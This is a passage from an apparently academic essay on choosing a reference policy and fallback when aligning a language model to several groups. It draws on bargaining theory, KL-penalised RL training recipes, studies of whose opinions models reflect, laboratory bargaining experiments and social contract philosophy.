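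Srewa and colleagues also include a supervised fine-tuned baseline, trained on the most common answer to each question across all groups. As a reference policy, it clearly favors groups that often agree with the majority, because they start with a better fallback. The adaptive rule does not use that fallback. It starts every group's running score at zero and bases later weights on absolute scores, so it targets equal scores across groups rather than equal gains over the baseline.

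Response B in the running example has the same effect. It gives both parties 0.70, and the rule switches to a plain average when their scores are equal, which also favours B. Party 1 would remain 0.04 below its reference reward. The server could measure from the reference instead by subtracting each group's score under the fine-tuned model before computing the weights. This would move the method toward the egalitarian solution.

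The study summarises results by the average score and the lowest score across groups. Both can rise even if one group's score falls. For example, three groups might start at 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50 and end at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The average rises from 0.67 to 0.75 and the minimum from 0.50 to 0.70, but the first group's score falls by 0.10. Testing individual rationality therefore requires every group's change in score from the fine-tuned model.

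The switch to a plain average also changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. The adaptive weights add up to one, but the formula then divides by the number of groups, so with ten groups the combined reward is about a tenth as large as the plain average. Unless the training code rescales the rewards, a fixed β makes the penalty about ten times as strong relative to the reward before the switch as after it. The switch happens when the groups' scores are nearly equal, and the model would then be freer to move away from the reference just as the rule stops giving extra weight to the worst-off group.

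### Building the baseline into the reward

A developer can also transform each party's reward before adding the rewards together. Srewa and colleagues adapt their rule from a family of formulas that Park and others proposed in 2024,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{\alpha r_i}\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of parties. The formula approaches the plain average as $\alpha$ approaches zero and the smallest reward as $\alpha$ becomes very negative. Negative values build in diminishing returns, since an extra point for a party that already has a high reward counts for less. The formula responds sensibly if every party's reward rises by the same constant, but not if only one party's does.

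Centring the rewards on the reference solves that problem. One option is to replace each reward with the *log-sigmoid* of its distance from the party's reference average,

$$\tilde r_i(x,y)=-\log\!\big(1+e^{-(r_i(x,y)-d_i)}\big),$$

and to train on the sum. Near the reference average, this function has a slope of one half, the same as the weights in the running example, so the results are comparable at the same β. Far above the average it flattens out, while far below it keeps falling.

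| β | Equal sum | Sum of centred log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| reference | (0.740, 0.340) | (0.740, 0.340) |
| 0.1 | (0.718, 0.542) | (0.757, 0.524) |
| 0.05 | (0.703, 0.669) | (0.712, 0.668) |
| near 0 | (0.700, 0.700) | (0.700, 0.700) |

At β = 0.1, the transformation turns party 1's loss into a gain, and party 2 loses little. Response C scores lower because it is far below party 1's reference average. But party 1 loses this protection when β is small. The transformation applies to each response separately, so the result is still a single fixed reward, and training with a small β concentrates on the highest-scoring response, which is B. B leaves party 1 only 0.04 worse off, so the transformation barely penalizes it.

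The Nash solution also has diminishing returns, but it applies the logarithm to each party's expected gain over the whole policy, so it can require a mixture of A and B. A fixed transformation of individual rewards cannot impose that requirement at every β. The transformation is an easy way to reduce losses, but a developer who uses it still needs a floor.

### Objectives in place of people

None of these language model experiments maximises gains over a fixed reference policy, so none directly tests the bargaining solutions derived earlier. Most also treat objectives, not people, as the parties, as the common-agency experiments did, and a lower score on one objective need not make any person worse off. In the instruction-following test, Nash-MTL lowered helpfulness by 0.13 and raised the share of instructions obeyed by 0.17. A user who cares equally about both would be slightly better off,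 but one who wants long answers would not.

Srewa and colleagues come closer to modelling people, but their target for each group is the output of another model trained to predict the group's survey answers. That model supplies both the training rewards and the standard for the final evaluation, so if it misrepresents a small group, training can move toward the wrong answers and the evaluation will still show an improvement. The reward models in Tan and colleagues' study create a similar risk. Using a separate judge reduces that risk but does not remove it, because the judge is also a language model and may share the reward models' biases.

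Using only two or three objectives also makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. With many parties, there may be no update to the policy that helps everyone, and a few small groups can end up worse off while every summary score improves.

A more informative experiment would collect preferences from identifiable groups and set aside some members' judgements for evaluation. It would score the reference and the trained model on the same new prompts, and report the change for each group with its margin of error. It would compare an ordinary weighted sum, the same sum with each group's reference score as a floor, and the three bargaining solutions, all within the same KL limit so that any difference would come from the rule and not from how far each model had moved.

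## Measurements of whose views the candidate reference models reflect

A group that the reference policy already serves well has a strong fallback in bargaining, and under all three bargaining solutions a stronger fallback never hurts the group that has it. Most of the evidence about which groups have this advantage is indirect and comes from comparing a model's answers to opinion questions with the answers of each group's members.

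### Survey answers by group

The usual method comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, then compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. If a question has $N$ ordered answers, the agreement score is

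$$1-\frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps along the scale that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and the other half gives the next answer down. On a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a great deal" scores 0.83.

The table compares two OpenAI models, davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned with human feedback.

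| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under 30,000 dollars | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of 100,000 dollars or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model agreed less with every group, but the drop was smallest for liberals and high earners, so the ranking of the groups changed. If these scores were utilities, switching the reference from davinci to text-davinci-003 would lower every group's fallback and turn the poorest group's lead of 0.024 over the richest into a deficit of 0.016.

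All scores fell, partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer, while members of real groups disagree. A reference model this concentrated is also hard to move under a KL penalty.

The liberal, educated and wealthy groups that the models shifted toward resemble the workers who rated responses for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older, an age group that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues cannot confirm the link because OpenAI's production data are not public. AI21's tuned model kept roughly the same pattern as the base models, which suggests that tuning does not always cause this shift.

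### Matched pairs of base and tuned models

Vendors had not fully described the models in the 2023 study, so it could not cleanly isolate the effect of tuning. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used 11 base models and 12 instruction-tuned ones from five open families, including 11 matched pairs. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails on five-point scales. The study compared their ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 people, using the same kind of agreement score.

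With no demographic information in the prompt, the models agreed most with White and college-educated annotators. The average gap in agreement between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. To close these gaps, about 36 percent of the probability would have to move one step along the scale for base models, and about 19 percent for tuned ones. Agreement with men and with women differed by less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most tuned models were closest to the youngest.

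Here tuning raised overall agreement by 0.077, whereas in the 2023 comparison the tuned model agreed less with everyone. The tasks and models differ, so neither result shows whether tuned references serve people better in general. The racial gaps shrink when each group has the same number of annotators, and the order of the groups changes for some base models.

How researchers elicit a model's answers can affect its measured agreement with a group more than the choice of group does. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys. For the five models in the main results, average agreement was 64 percent when the researchers sampled answers repeatedly and 80 percent when they asked the model to write out a distribution of opinion. The sampled answers are more relevant to a disagreement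 point, because expected reward depends on the responses the model actually gives.

Kambhatla and colleagues also fitted a statistical correction to real survey answers. It improved agreement by 16.3 percent on average but reduced it for some groups. The correction adjusts the recorded distribution and leaves the model's responses unchanged, so it would not change anyone's fallback.

### Predicting people and pleasing them

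Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predict 10,050 human decisions in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and coordination or cooperation. For each decision, they recorded the probability that a model gave to options such as accepting an offer. They then correlated these probabilities with people's choices.

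The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. Its advantage fell from almost 10:1 to 5:1 when both models received identical plain-text prompts. Tuned models predicted better in one-shot games (by about 4:1), choices between lotteries (by about 2:1), and the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves models toward behaviour that people endorse, and away from the retaliation and reciprocity that develop over repeated play.

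A tuned reference model can predict a group's behaviour badly and still give the group a high fallback reward, so bad predictions alone are not an argument against using one. A party's reward measures how much it values a response, and people may value a fair or patient answer that they would not have given themselves.

Agreement with survey answers can mislead in the same way. Suppose 60 percent of a group would answer yes to a question and 40 percent no. Each member gets a reward of 1 from a response that takes their side, 0 from one that takes the other side, and 0.7 from a balanced discussion.

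| Model's behaviour | Agreement score | Group's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers yes 60 percent of the time and no 40 percent | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Always answers yes | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Gives a balanced discussion, but picks no if forced to choose | 0.4 | 0.70 |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether multiple-choice results carry over to ordinary conversation. A reward function has to reflect how much people care about a view, while surveys record only how many people hold it. Many prompts, such as requests for code, involve no opinion.

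A model can also score well on separate questions while combining views unrealistically. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) compared simulated answers to 193 World Values Survey questions with the real answers of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. Fine-tuning on Reddit posts from each group matched the answers to individual questions better than prompting a model to adopt the group's perspective. Prompting was slightly better at reproducing which answers rise and fall together across groups, but neither method matched the human pattern. This comparison of patterns is a rough test, because with only ten groups a few unusual averages can produce strong correlations. Combinations of views still matter for long responses, which can join several popular opinions into a position that hardly anyone holds.

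### Ratings and feedback from different groups

A developer would need each group's ratings of the reference model's own responses to place a real disagreement point. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings of this kind from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The responses came from a set of 1,761 on gender-related topics. This produced 27,375 ratings, and people who rated the same response disagreed in 85 percent of cases.

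In an ordinal regression that adjusted for participants' other characteristics, men rated responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. If the model that wrote the responses were the reference, ratings like these could serve as disagreement utilities for this narrow set of prompts. But Ali and colleagues chose that model partly because it lacked safety filtering, so few developers would use it as a reference.

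Ratings also depend on how each group uses the scale. A group that always rates half a point more generously has a higher recorded fallback, even though the model serves it no better. Measuring gains over the fallback cancels this difference, as it does for learned rewards, but only if the same group rates both models.

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on feedback from different groups, using direct preference optimization. They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results instead of having each group rate them. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's feedback gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's.

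These experiments show that the source of the feedback changes the model, but they do not show which group prefers the result. Black participants had given the original responses higher ratings for emotional awareness, so their feedback may have changed the models less, and they may have been just as satisfied with the outcome. GPT-4o-mini applies one standard to every model, so its scores cannot show how satisfied each group was.

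The way developers process ratings had a larger effect. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating of each response. The gap of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback. A developer who recruits a balanced set of raters can still lose much of what the minority contributed by keeping only the majority's ratings.

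The group-by-group experiment proposed in the previous section would need such ratings of both models, ideally on prompts that each group's members actually write. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, 800 independent ratings of each model would give a standard error of 0.05 for a group's gain, which is just enough to distinguish a gain of 0.1 from no change.

Occhipinti and colleagues' results are a reason not to use simulated raters, even though they would be cheaper. When the researchers asked tuned models to rate as a Black annotator would, agreement with Black annotators fell by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 for offensiveness. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly at the overall average, but asking tuned models to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. A disagreement point estimated from simulated raters would include the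 model's stereotypes about each group.

### What current training recipes do with the reference

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how they treat the reference. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), most papers keep a KL penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for materials science, penalises departures from its supervised fine-tuned version to prevent language degradation, format drift and outputs that exploit the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects a bias in GRPO's estimate of the divergence where it keeps a penalty.

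Other recipes replace the reference during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run on a 32-billion-parameter model that used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses a coefficient of 0.0001 and resets the reference when test results stall or get worse. NVIDIA argues that the penalty for leaving a fixed reference eventually dominates the objective and blocks useful changes. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy as the anchor.

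Many recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) calls it unnecessary because training a model to reason at length moves it far from its starting point anyway. *DAPO* also scores answers with a fixed rule, so there is no learned reward model to over-optimise. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo as also omitting the penalty, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL as keeping it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the policy and the reference did not fit together in the memory of two graphics processors.

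Even where a penalty remains, coefficients this small barely limit the optimum. At β = 0.0001, a response that starts a million times less likely than another needs a reward only 0.0014 higher to become equally likely. The penalty can still have a strong effect during training. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a coefficient of 0.001 quickly pulled the model back toward its reference in the second stage, and the developers dropped the penalty. The pull may have been strong because GRPO uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so when all the sampled responses earn the same reward, only the penalty affects the update.

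A KL term does not always refer to a status quo. The from-scratch training experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalise divergence from the policy that produced the latest batch of responses. Removing this penalty made the GRPO baseline collapse when rewards were sparse, so the penalty stabilises training without protecting any earlier model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4 uses KL divergence to measure how far the model is from teacher models it should copy. The teachers' behaviour is closer to a goal than to a fallback.

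### When only the starting point remains

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) formally states the usual setup, in which training starts from the reference model and the penalty is computed relative to it. Without the penalty, the reference model is only the starting point.

The starting model still influences the result if training is short. An earlier section showed that many small updates add up to one update with a much weaker penalty, so the number of steps takes over the role of β. The starting model's influence fades as training continues, and nothing in the objective restores it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports this kind of gradual increase in divergence from the reference during reinforcement learning. Training also cannot reinforce a response that the model never produces, so responses missing from the starting model can remain missing.

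Dropping the penalty matters most to a party that cares about something the rewards ignore. Under the closed-form solution, responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference. For example, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a model for English and eight Indian languages with rewards that did not require an answer in the language of the request. Mathematics, science and instruction following improved, but the share of Indian-language reading questions that the model answered in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent.

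A strong penalty could prevent such a shift on the prompts used in training. Suppose English answers receive 0.01 more reward on average. Their share would rise from 8.7 to only 9.5 percent at β = 0.1, but would exceed 99.9 percent at β = 0.001. If no training prompts are in a group's language, the penalty does not directly protect that group at any β.

The disagreement point does not depend on the penalty. A developer can score the starting model for each party once, before training, and use those scores as floors, without keeping a second model in memory.

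The developer also has to choose which earlier model to score as the fallback. Raj and colleagues' released model scored 5.2 points higher on Indian-language tests and 1.7 points lower on English ones than an earlier checkpoint of the same architecture. An unreleased version with an added reward for Indian-language answers scored 14.6 points higher and 5.4 points lower. If the earlier checkpoint is the fallback, English speakers lose under both versions. If the fallback is instead the model from just before reinforcement learning, people who ask reading questions in Indian languages lose under the released version, because it now usually answers them in English.

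## Laboratory and survey studies of human compromise

Group ratings can show how well a reference model serves each party, but not whether people would accept an agreement that measures gains relative to that model. Evidence on that question comes from surveys, which ask people to judge compromises between others, and from laboratory experiments, which pay people to reach their own agreements.

### Sums and products

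Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States to pick the "best compromise" among three proposals from a local health department. Each proposal affected three groups of equal size. Depending on the version of the study, the proposals shortened the wait for an appointment or the journey to it, lowered the cost of a visit, or lengthened lives. For example, one proposal might save every group 51 dollars a visit, while another might save two groups 101 dollars and the third group 1 dollar.

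The study compared two rules, maximising the sum of the three outcomes and maximising their product. The rules usually agree. In a "focused" set, where every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, they conflicted in 162 of 19,657 scenarios. The researchers tested 18 of these conflicts, along with scenarios where both rules favour the same proposal.

Some people saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area. Others saw a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume. The rest saw both charts or neither. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. The researchers also gave the task to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each rule.

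| Visual aid | Conflict: people, product | Conflict: people, sum | Conflict: GPT-4, product | No conflict: people, shared choice | No conflict: GPT-4, shared choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76 | 12 | 83 | 73 | 45 |
| Volume | 67 | 18 | 93 | 64 | 65 |
| Both | 73 | 11 | 90 | 76 | 45 |
| None | 54 | 17 | 88 | 42 | 40 |

In every condition, people preferred the proposal that was best under the product rule, even with the area chart, which makes the sum easy to see. Without a chart, they found the task hard and picked the proposal that was best under both rules only 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

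The focused scenarios cannot distinguish the product rule from a simple preference for equality. With outcomes of 1, 51 and 101, the product and the sum conflict only when the choice is between 51 for everyone and 101 for two people with 1 for the third. Maximising the smallest outcome would also select the equal proposal. A second set of scenarios drew outcomes at random from 1 to 101, and the product and the sum conflicted in 17 percent of them. People again preferred the product to the sum, and also to maximising the smallest outcome. But in the focused scenarios, a sum with a moderate penalty for inequality gives the same results as the product. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a plain sum than for the product in particular.

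Moore and colleagues also looked for cases in existing datasets where the rules disagree. They found disagreements in 89 of 12,600 comparisons built from the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars, in 3 of 291 comparisons of how demographic groups judge everyday behaviour, and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of values that bear on everyday dilemmas. The last result is 1.5 percent, although the paper prints 15. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers turn the data into utilities.

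GPT-4 never chose the proposal with the largest sum when the sum and product rules conflicted. Moore and colleagues report an important misalignment with people because GPT-4 often rejected the proposal that both rules favour. In the focused set, however, this gap appears only in the two conditions that included the area chart or its description. With the volume aid or no aid, GPT-4 and the human participants chose the shared proposal about equally often. Claude 3 gave similar results, while the older davinci-002 answered at about chance level. GPT-4 could identify the largest sum or product when asked to, so difficulty with arithmetic alone does not explain its answers.

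Every group in the study had the same disagreement point. The paper sets it at 1, although multiplying raw outcomes amounts to setting it at 0. The scenarios described only improvements. People learned, for example, that a group would save 51 dollars, but not what it had paid before, and no proposal left any group worse off. The study therefore supports products over sums when no group is known to start ahead, but it did not test unequal starting points such as (0.74, 0.34) in the example with responses A, B and C.

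### Experiments that change the fallback

Laboratory experiments on bargaining vary the disagreement point. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), pairs of people divided a sum of money. The researchers randomly drew unequal disagreement payoffs, the amounts each person would get without an agreement. When either person's disagreement payoff changed, agreements moved only about half as far as theory predicts. If Anna would get 20 dollars without an agreement and the other person nothing, the Nash solution for dividing 100 dollars gives her 60. Half the predicted response would give her about 55.

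A model in which people also care about the other person's payoff explains this weak response. Risk aversion does not explain it, and neither does inexperience, because the response stayed weak in later rounds.

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) varied both the fallbacks and the value of the goods. Two anonymous people had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. They could chat and exchange proposals. If they failed to agree, each kept a fixed number of hens. The 210 participants, in Paris and Tokyo, each faced up to 12 such situations.

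In one situation, all hens were equally productive and the fallbacks were 90 and 30 hens. The bargaining solutions and two simpler rules predict different agreements in this case.

| Rule | Stronger party | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian | 105 | 45 |
| Deal-me-out | 90 | 60 |
| Equal division | 75 | 75 |

*Deal-me-out* divides the payoffs equally unless that would leave one person below their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly their fallback and the other gets the rest. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's work on outside options supports this rule.

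Across all the situations, equal division was the most common agreement, and deal-me-out was closest to the agreements on average. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions predicted poorly, partly because both are scale invariant, whereas people made money payoffs more equal by giving fewer hens to whoever had the more productive ones.

Some people even accepted less than their fallback. In the situation with equally productive hens, 21 percent of agreements left one side below its fallback. In another situation, the stronger party's hens laid twice as many eggs, so its fallback was worth 180 and the weaker party's was worth 30. Equal payoffs meant 100 each, 80 less than the stronger party's fallback. Even so, 52 percent of agreements left someone below their fallback (67.5 percent in Paris and 38.1 percent in Tokyo).

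People also turned down gains they considered too unequal. In 64 percent of the pairs that failed to agree, the party with the lower fallback refused to accept less than its partner, even when the partner's first offer was better than that fallback. Individual rationality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for people to accept an agreement.

In the example with responses A, B and C, deal-me-out would give the parties 0.740 and 0.607, compared with 0.797 and 0.473 under the Nash solution. Adjusting for unequal fallbacks half as much as the Nash solution does would have a similar effect. Both parties get 0.70 when their fallbacks are equal, and moving halfway from there to the Nash outcome gives 0.749 and 0.587. If these experiments are a guide, people would let party 1 keep roughly what it has under the reference policy, but would not let it use that advantage to claim a large share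 of the gains. The equal sum with a floor under party 1's reward gives much the same result when the KL penalty is weak.

### Equal gains against the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

When both fallbacks are zero and the parties divide a fixed sum of money, the three bargaining solutions give the same answer. In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello made the answers differ by limiting one side's ability to pay. A buyer and a seller had two minutes to agree on a quantity of a good and a payment in tokens. A buyer with few tokens could not compensate the seller for producing much, so the buyer could gain far more than the seller.

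The experiment compared the Nash solution with Kalai's proportional solution, which is the egalitarian solution when both sides have equal bargaining power. The table shows the buyer's gain in points. The Kalai-Smorodinsky column is calculated from the experiment's published cost and value functions.

| Buyer's tokens | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
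| 30 | 54.4 | 56.9 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 60 | 58.2 | 60.0 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| 315 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 |

The observed gains are close to the egalitarian solution throughout. They rise steadily with the number of tokens, while the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions predict a rise followed by a fall. Steinerberger cites this experiment as evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky than to Nash. But with 30 or 60 tokens, Kalai-Smorodinsky is even further from the data than Nash is, and Duffy and colleagues note that its prediction fails.

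Choosing equality reduced the total gain. With 30 tokens, the two sides together gained 53.2 points on average, compared with 74.0 under the Nash solution, which divides the gains less equally. This fits the suspicion that many people in the focused health scenarios were choosing equality rather than the largest Nash product.

But the bargainers did not always split the gains equally. In another treatment, agreements on a buyer's proposal always took effect, while agreements on a seller's proposal only sometimes did. This strengthened the buyers' position and raised their share from 50 percent to between 54 and 57 percent. Duffy and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Galeotti and others in which pairs chose from a short list of allocations. When an equal allocation would have lowered the total, a substantial proportion of people chose the unequal allocation with the highest total.

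In the buyer and seller experiment, both fallbacks were zero, so equal gains and equal final payoffs were the same. The experiment therefore supports the egalitarian solution over the other two, but it does not support measuring gains from the reference policy. Navarro and Veszteg used unequal fallbacks, and deal-me-out described their agreements better than the egalitarian solution did.

### From laboratory divisions to model training

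These experiments are good evidence about what people accept when a division is small and explicit. Participants could see everyone's payoff in the same unit, usually money. Learned rewards have no shared zero or unit, so a developer cannot tell from comparison data alone when two parties have equal payoffs. Deal-me-out and equal division both require that information. People ignored scale invariance in the laboratory, but it is useful in training because the units of learned rewards are arbitrary.

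Participants in these experiments could also end the talks and receive the disagreement payoff, which the groups served by a language model cannot do. These payoffs depended on randomly assigned roles, which may be why participants gave them so little weight. People might more strongly defend a service they have relied on for years, or they might see its advantages as equally arbitrary. What people accept in a laboratory does not settle whether such advantages deserve protection.

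The number of decisions differs too. People can compare the three outcomes of a health proposal in a minute, but a model's policy affects millions of prompts, and a party may lose on some in exchange for larger gains on others. Someone who accepts an average score of 0.74 has not necessarily accepted the individual responses behind it. The survey participants were also a selected group, since only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed the test on reading the charts, and they judged between other people's interests rather than defending their own.

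### A test with an existing model as the starting point

A more direct test would repeat the health-policy task with AI models. Participants would learn how satisfied three equal-sized groups are with an existing assistant, then choose among three replacements. Suppose the existing assistant scores 60 out of 100 with group 1 and 30 with each of the other two.

| Replacement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Treatment of the existing assistant that favours it |
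|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 58 | 58 | 58 | ignore it |
| Q | 62 | 53 | 53 | use it only as a floor |
| R | 72 | 45 | 45 | measure gains from it |

P has the highest total and the highest product of raw scores, but it leaves group 1 slightly worse off. Among the replacements that harm nobody, Q has the highest total and is the most equal. R has the highest product of gains, and its smallest gain is larger than the smallest gain under either of the others. R would also be the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice among the three.

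Other participants would see the same replacements but learn that the existing assistant scores 30 with every group. P then has the highest total and is also best under the Nash product and the egalitarian rule, while Q is best under Kalai-Smorodinsky because group 1 could gain more than the others. The size of any shift toward Q or R in the unequal version would show how much weight people give to the starting point. The balance between Q and R would show whether they treat it as a floor or as a baseline for sharing gains.

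The researchers could also vary how they describe the starting point: as a model already in service, a model that a company happened to train first, or a random assignment of scores. If the answers changed, that would show that people's views about a reference policy depend on its history as well as on the utilities it provides. Some participants should belong to the groups in question and read samples of each model's responses before choosing, because scores alone would recreate the small, explicit division tasks of the earlier experiments.

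Such a study would need more people than the original. With one answer each from 102 people per condition, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference as small as 40 versus 50 percent would take nearly 400 people per condition.

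## Philosophical arguments about the authority of the status quo

People in bargaining experiments gave little weight to fallbacks that came from a randomly assigned role. Whether a starting position ever deserves weight is a moral question that social contract theorists have long had to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every social contract theory describes an initial situation, which is the "no agreement position" of bargaining theory. Philosophers disagree about what this situation should include, and their answers suggest different reference policies.

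### Starting from what exists

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan gives a well-known argument for beginning with existing arrangements: "We start from here, from where we are." Without endorsing these arrangements, Buchanan says in the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* that almost anyone would prefer some alternative, but that any change has to start from the rights people actually hold.

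Everyone can consent to a reform that leaves each person at least as well off as now. Someone has to impose any other reform, and Buchanan asks who would have the right to do so and where that right would come from. Stability is another reason to start from the status quo, because people plan their lives around existing rules and are more likely to obey rules that give them roughly what they could expect from a new negotiation. Requiring unanimity also avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, since each person only has to compare the proposal with their own current position.

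Buchanan's status quo can change. In one example, A would end up with 10 units and B with 2 if social order collapsed. They agree to disarm, which saves each of them 5 units and leaves them with 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that a collapse would now leave them with 6 each. A may then accept a new division of 13 and 9, because B has less and less reason to respect the old one. Sharing the savings equally from the new fallback would give them 11 each, so A concedes half the difference between 15 and 11.

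In a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2013), Peter Boettke reads Buchanan's endorsement of the status quo as purely analytical, not normative. On that reading, reform starts from the status quo, but it doesn't follow that anyone deserves their starting position.

For a language model, Buchanan's reasoning suggests using the last deployed model as the reference, since people have formed expectations about it. The usual reference in training is a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint that was never deployed, so no users have formed expectations about it. The choice is clear if one model already serves everyone, but not for a developer's first model or if the parties currently use different products.

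The example of A and B also suggests a second baseline, what each party would have if the shared project collapsed. The pressure to renegotiate favours whichever party could manage better alone. In the running example with responses A, B and C, the deployed model gives the parties 0.718 and 0.542, while a Nash bargain starting from separate models would give them 0.821 and 0.418. Party 2 has more under the deployed model than it could expect from a new negotiation, and by Buchanan's reasoning it might give up some of the difference to keep the arrangement secure.

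The argument from consent is weaker for a reference policy than for a constitution, because the parties never agreed to the training data. Buchanan would reply that few people agreed to their constitution either, and that we should judge existing rights as if they came from a contract, whatever their history. But he is discussing rights that a state enforces. Users usually have no right to a particular model's behaviour, and a developer can withdraw the model without asking them.

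### Prior advantage

A unanimity rule gives everyone a veto, including people whose position depends on an injustice. Critics of Buchanan point out that in a slave society, abolition would require the slaveholders' consent. John Rawls objected more generally in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He imagines people choosing principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they will be, so nobody can exploit a strong fallback.

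The objection applies even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose the reference policy still gives A 60 percent of the time and B 20 percent, but replaces C with an insulting answer worth 0 to party 1 and −1 to party 2. Party 1's fallback stays at 0.74, while party 2's falls from 0.34 to −0.06. The Nash outcome moves from (0.797, 0.473) to (0.883, 0.273). Party 2 ends up below its original fallback of 0.34 because the reference policy sometimes gives the insulting answer, even though the agreed policy never does.

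A defender of bargaining can reply that if morality is meant to benefit everyone who takes part, its terms must reflect bargaining power, or the stronger parties will stay out. This supports giving a party at least what it could get by leaving, but not giving party 1 more because the old model insulted party 2. If the developer is going to retire that model anyway, party 1 cannot bring the insults back by refusing to agree.

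Rawls's approach does not need a reference policy to set fallbacks. In the running example, if people behind the veil give priority to the worst-off party, they choose B, which gives each party 0.70. That choice is determinate only if 0.70 means the same for both parties, which comparison data cannot establish. Rawls's principles concern basic institutions and goods such as rights and income, so applying them to reward scores is an extrapolation.

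In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier took a position between Buchanan and Rawls. His bargainers know who they are and what they can offer, but they have to start from a fair position. Lehning's *Right Constraints?* quotes him: "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Gauthier therefore rejects Buchanan's baseline of what people would hold without cooperation, since it can include the proceeds of coercion. He replaces it with a *proviso*, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may improve their own situation by worsening someone else's. A person's situation is worsened, roughly, if they end up with less than they would have had without the interaction. Gauthier adds that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, so the appeal to stability supports his position as well as Buchanan's.

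The proviso answers part of Rawls's objection. It would exclude a fallback that one party had lowered as a threat, for example by submitting hostile training examples. It is less useful against the insulting reference if the insults came from old web pages that neither party wrote, because neither party took advantage of the other. It also permits advantages that harm nobody, such as having written more of the text the model trained on.

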